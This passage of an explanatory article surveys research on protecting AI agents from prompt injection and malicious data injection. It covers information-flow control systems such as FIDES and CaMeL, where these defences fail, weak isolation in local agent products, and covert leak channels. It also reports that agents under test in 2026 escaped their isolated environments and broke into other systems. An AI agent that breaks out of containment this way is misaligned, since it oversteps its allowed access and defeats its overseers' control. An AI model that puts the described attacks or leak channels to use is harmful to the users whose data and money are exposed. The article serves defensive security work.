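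*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that reduces the problem. When a tool returns data that would add restrictions to the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Other data enters the conversation as usual, so the model can see more than it could if FIDES hid every result. The model can also inspect a variable under controlled conditions, with limits on the form of the answer.

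Christodorescu and colleagues discuss two further remedies. One is to estimate how strongly each input influenced the output, for example by removing the input and seeing what changes. This would replace a firm rule with a probability. The other is to make exceptions, such as letting an agent release a specific piece of confidential information or trust a software tool's documentation for one purpose. Security researchers have long used such exceptions, but deciding who may authorise them is still difficult.

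### False information without orders

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from *malicious data injection*, in which the attacker supplies harmful data for the agent to use in a legitimate task. A coding agent might install a malicious software package, or an accounting agent might pay a bill with the attacker's account number on it.

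Separating instructions from data does not help when the agent is supposed to act on the data. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file has to determine who gets the money. Garby and colleagues note that four independently designed systems, including CaMeL, have trouble with mostly the same few cases in AgentDojo, and conclude that these cases mark a limit of information-flow control in general.

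An even more open request can undo the separation entirely. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' trials with the policies off, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with an option for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever the file said. CaMeL still followed this plan, but the plan allowed almost anything, so the attacker's instructions determined which actions the agent took.

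Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen face a similar difficulty. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model writes a program in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. A second model reports what is on the screen, and another check stops the program if it detects an attack. A misleading page that passes the check can still make the agent take the wrong branch.

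Restrictions outside the model can still reduce the damage. An attacker who changes the account number on a bill may divert that payment, but cannot make the agent empty the account if the plan contains only one payment and a policy limits the amount. A policy could also require the user's approval for a new recipient. Many companies already use this kind of check against forged invoices, which deceive human staff as well.

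### Isolation that does not isolate

These restrictions depend on software that can be badly built. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on a user's own computer, and three similar products. One of the three was designed with security as a main goal, and another runs an existing agent inside a protective layer. All four products put trusted and untrusted text into the same model's context. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so there was no real barrier between the two kinds of code. Several of the protections failed against attackers with modest abilities.

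Even CaMeL's interpreter can miss some leaks. Garby and colleagues found that its labels can miss indirect influence. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted label, although its value reveals that the email doesn't contain the word. Tallam and Miller describe leaks through an agent's visible behaviour. If an agent visits a website once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, without receiving any labelled data.

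A more serious objection is that capable models will find such gaps themselves. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environments through a shared service and broke into other systems. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the isolation failed because it violated their principles by letting the service make outside requests that nobody had authorised. That is a fair account of this case, but something similar could be said after any escape. The principles describe what a secure system must achieve, and an engineer can believe that a system satisfies them until someone finds a path that nobody was checking.

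Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an explicit policy at least makes such failures easier to repair. Engineers can see which rule allowed an action and check the rules without waiting for an attack. If they narrow the set of permitted actions and the monitor works correctly, everything the policy used to forbid stays forbidden. Retraining a model to resist a new attack doesn't guarantee that it will still resist earlier ones.
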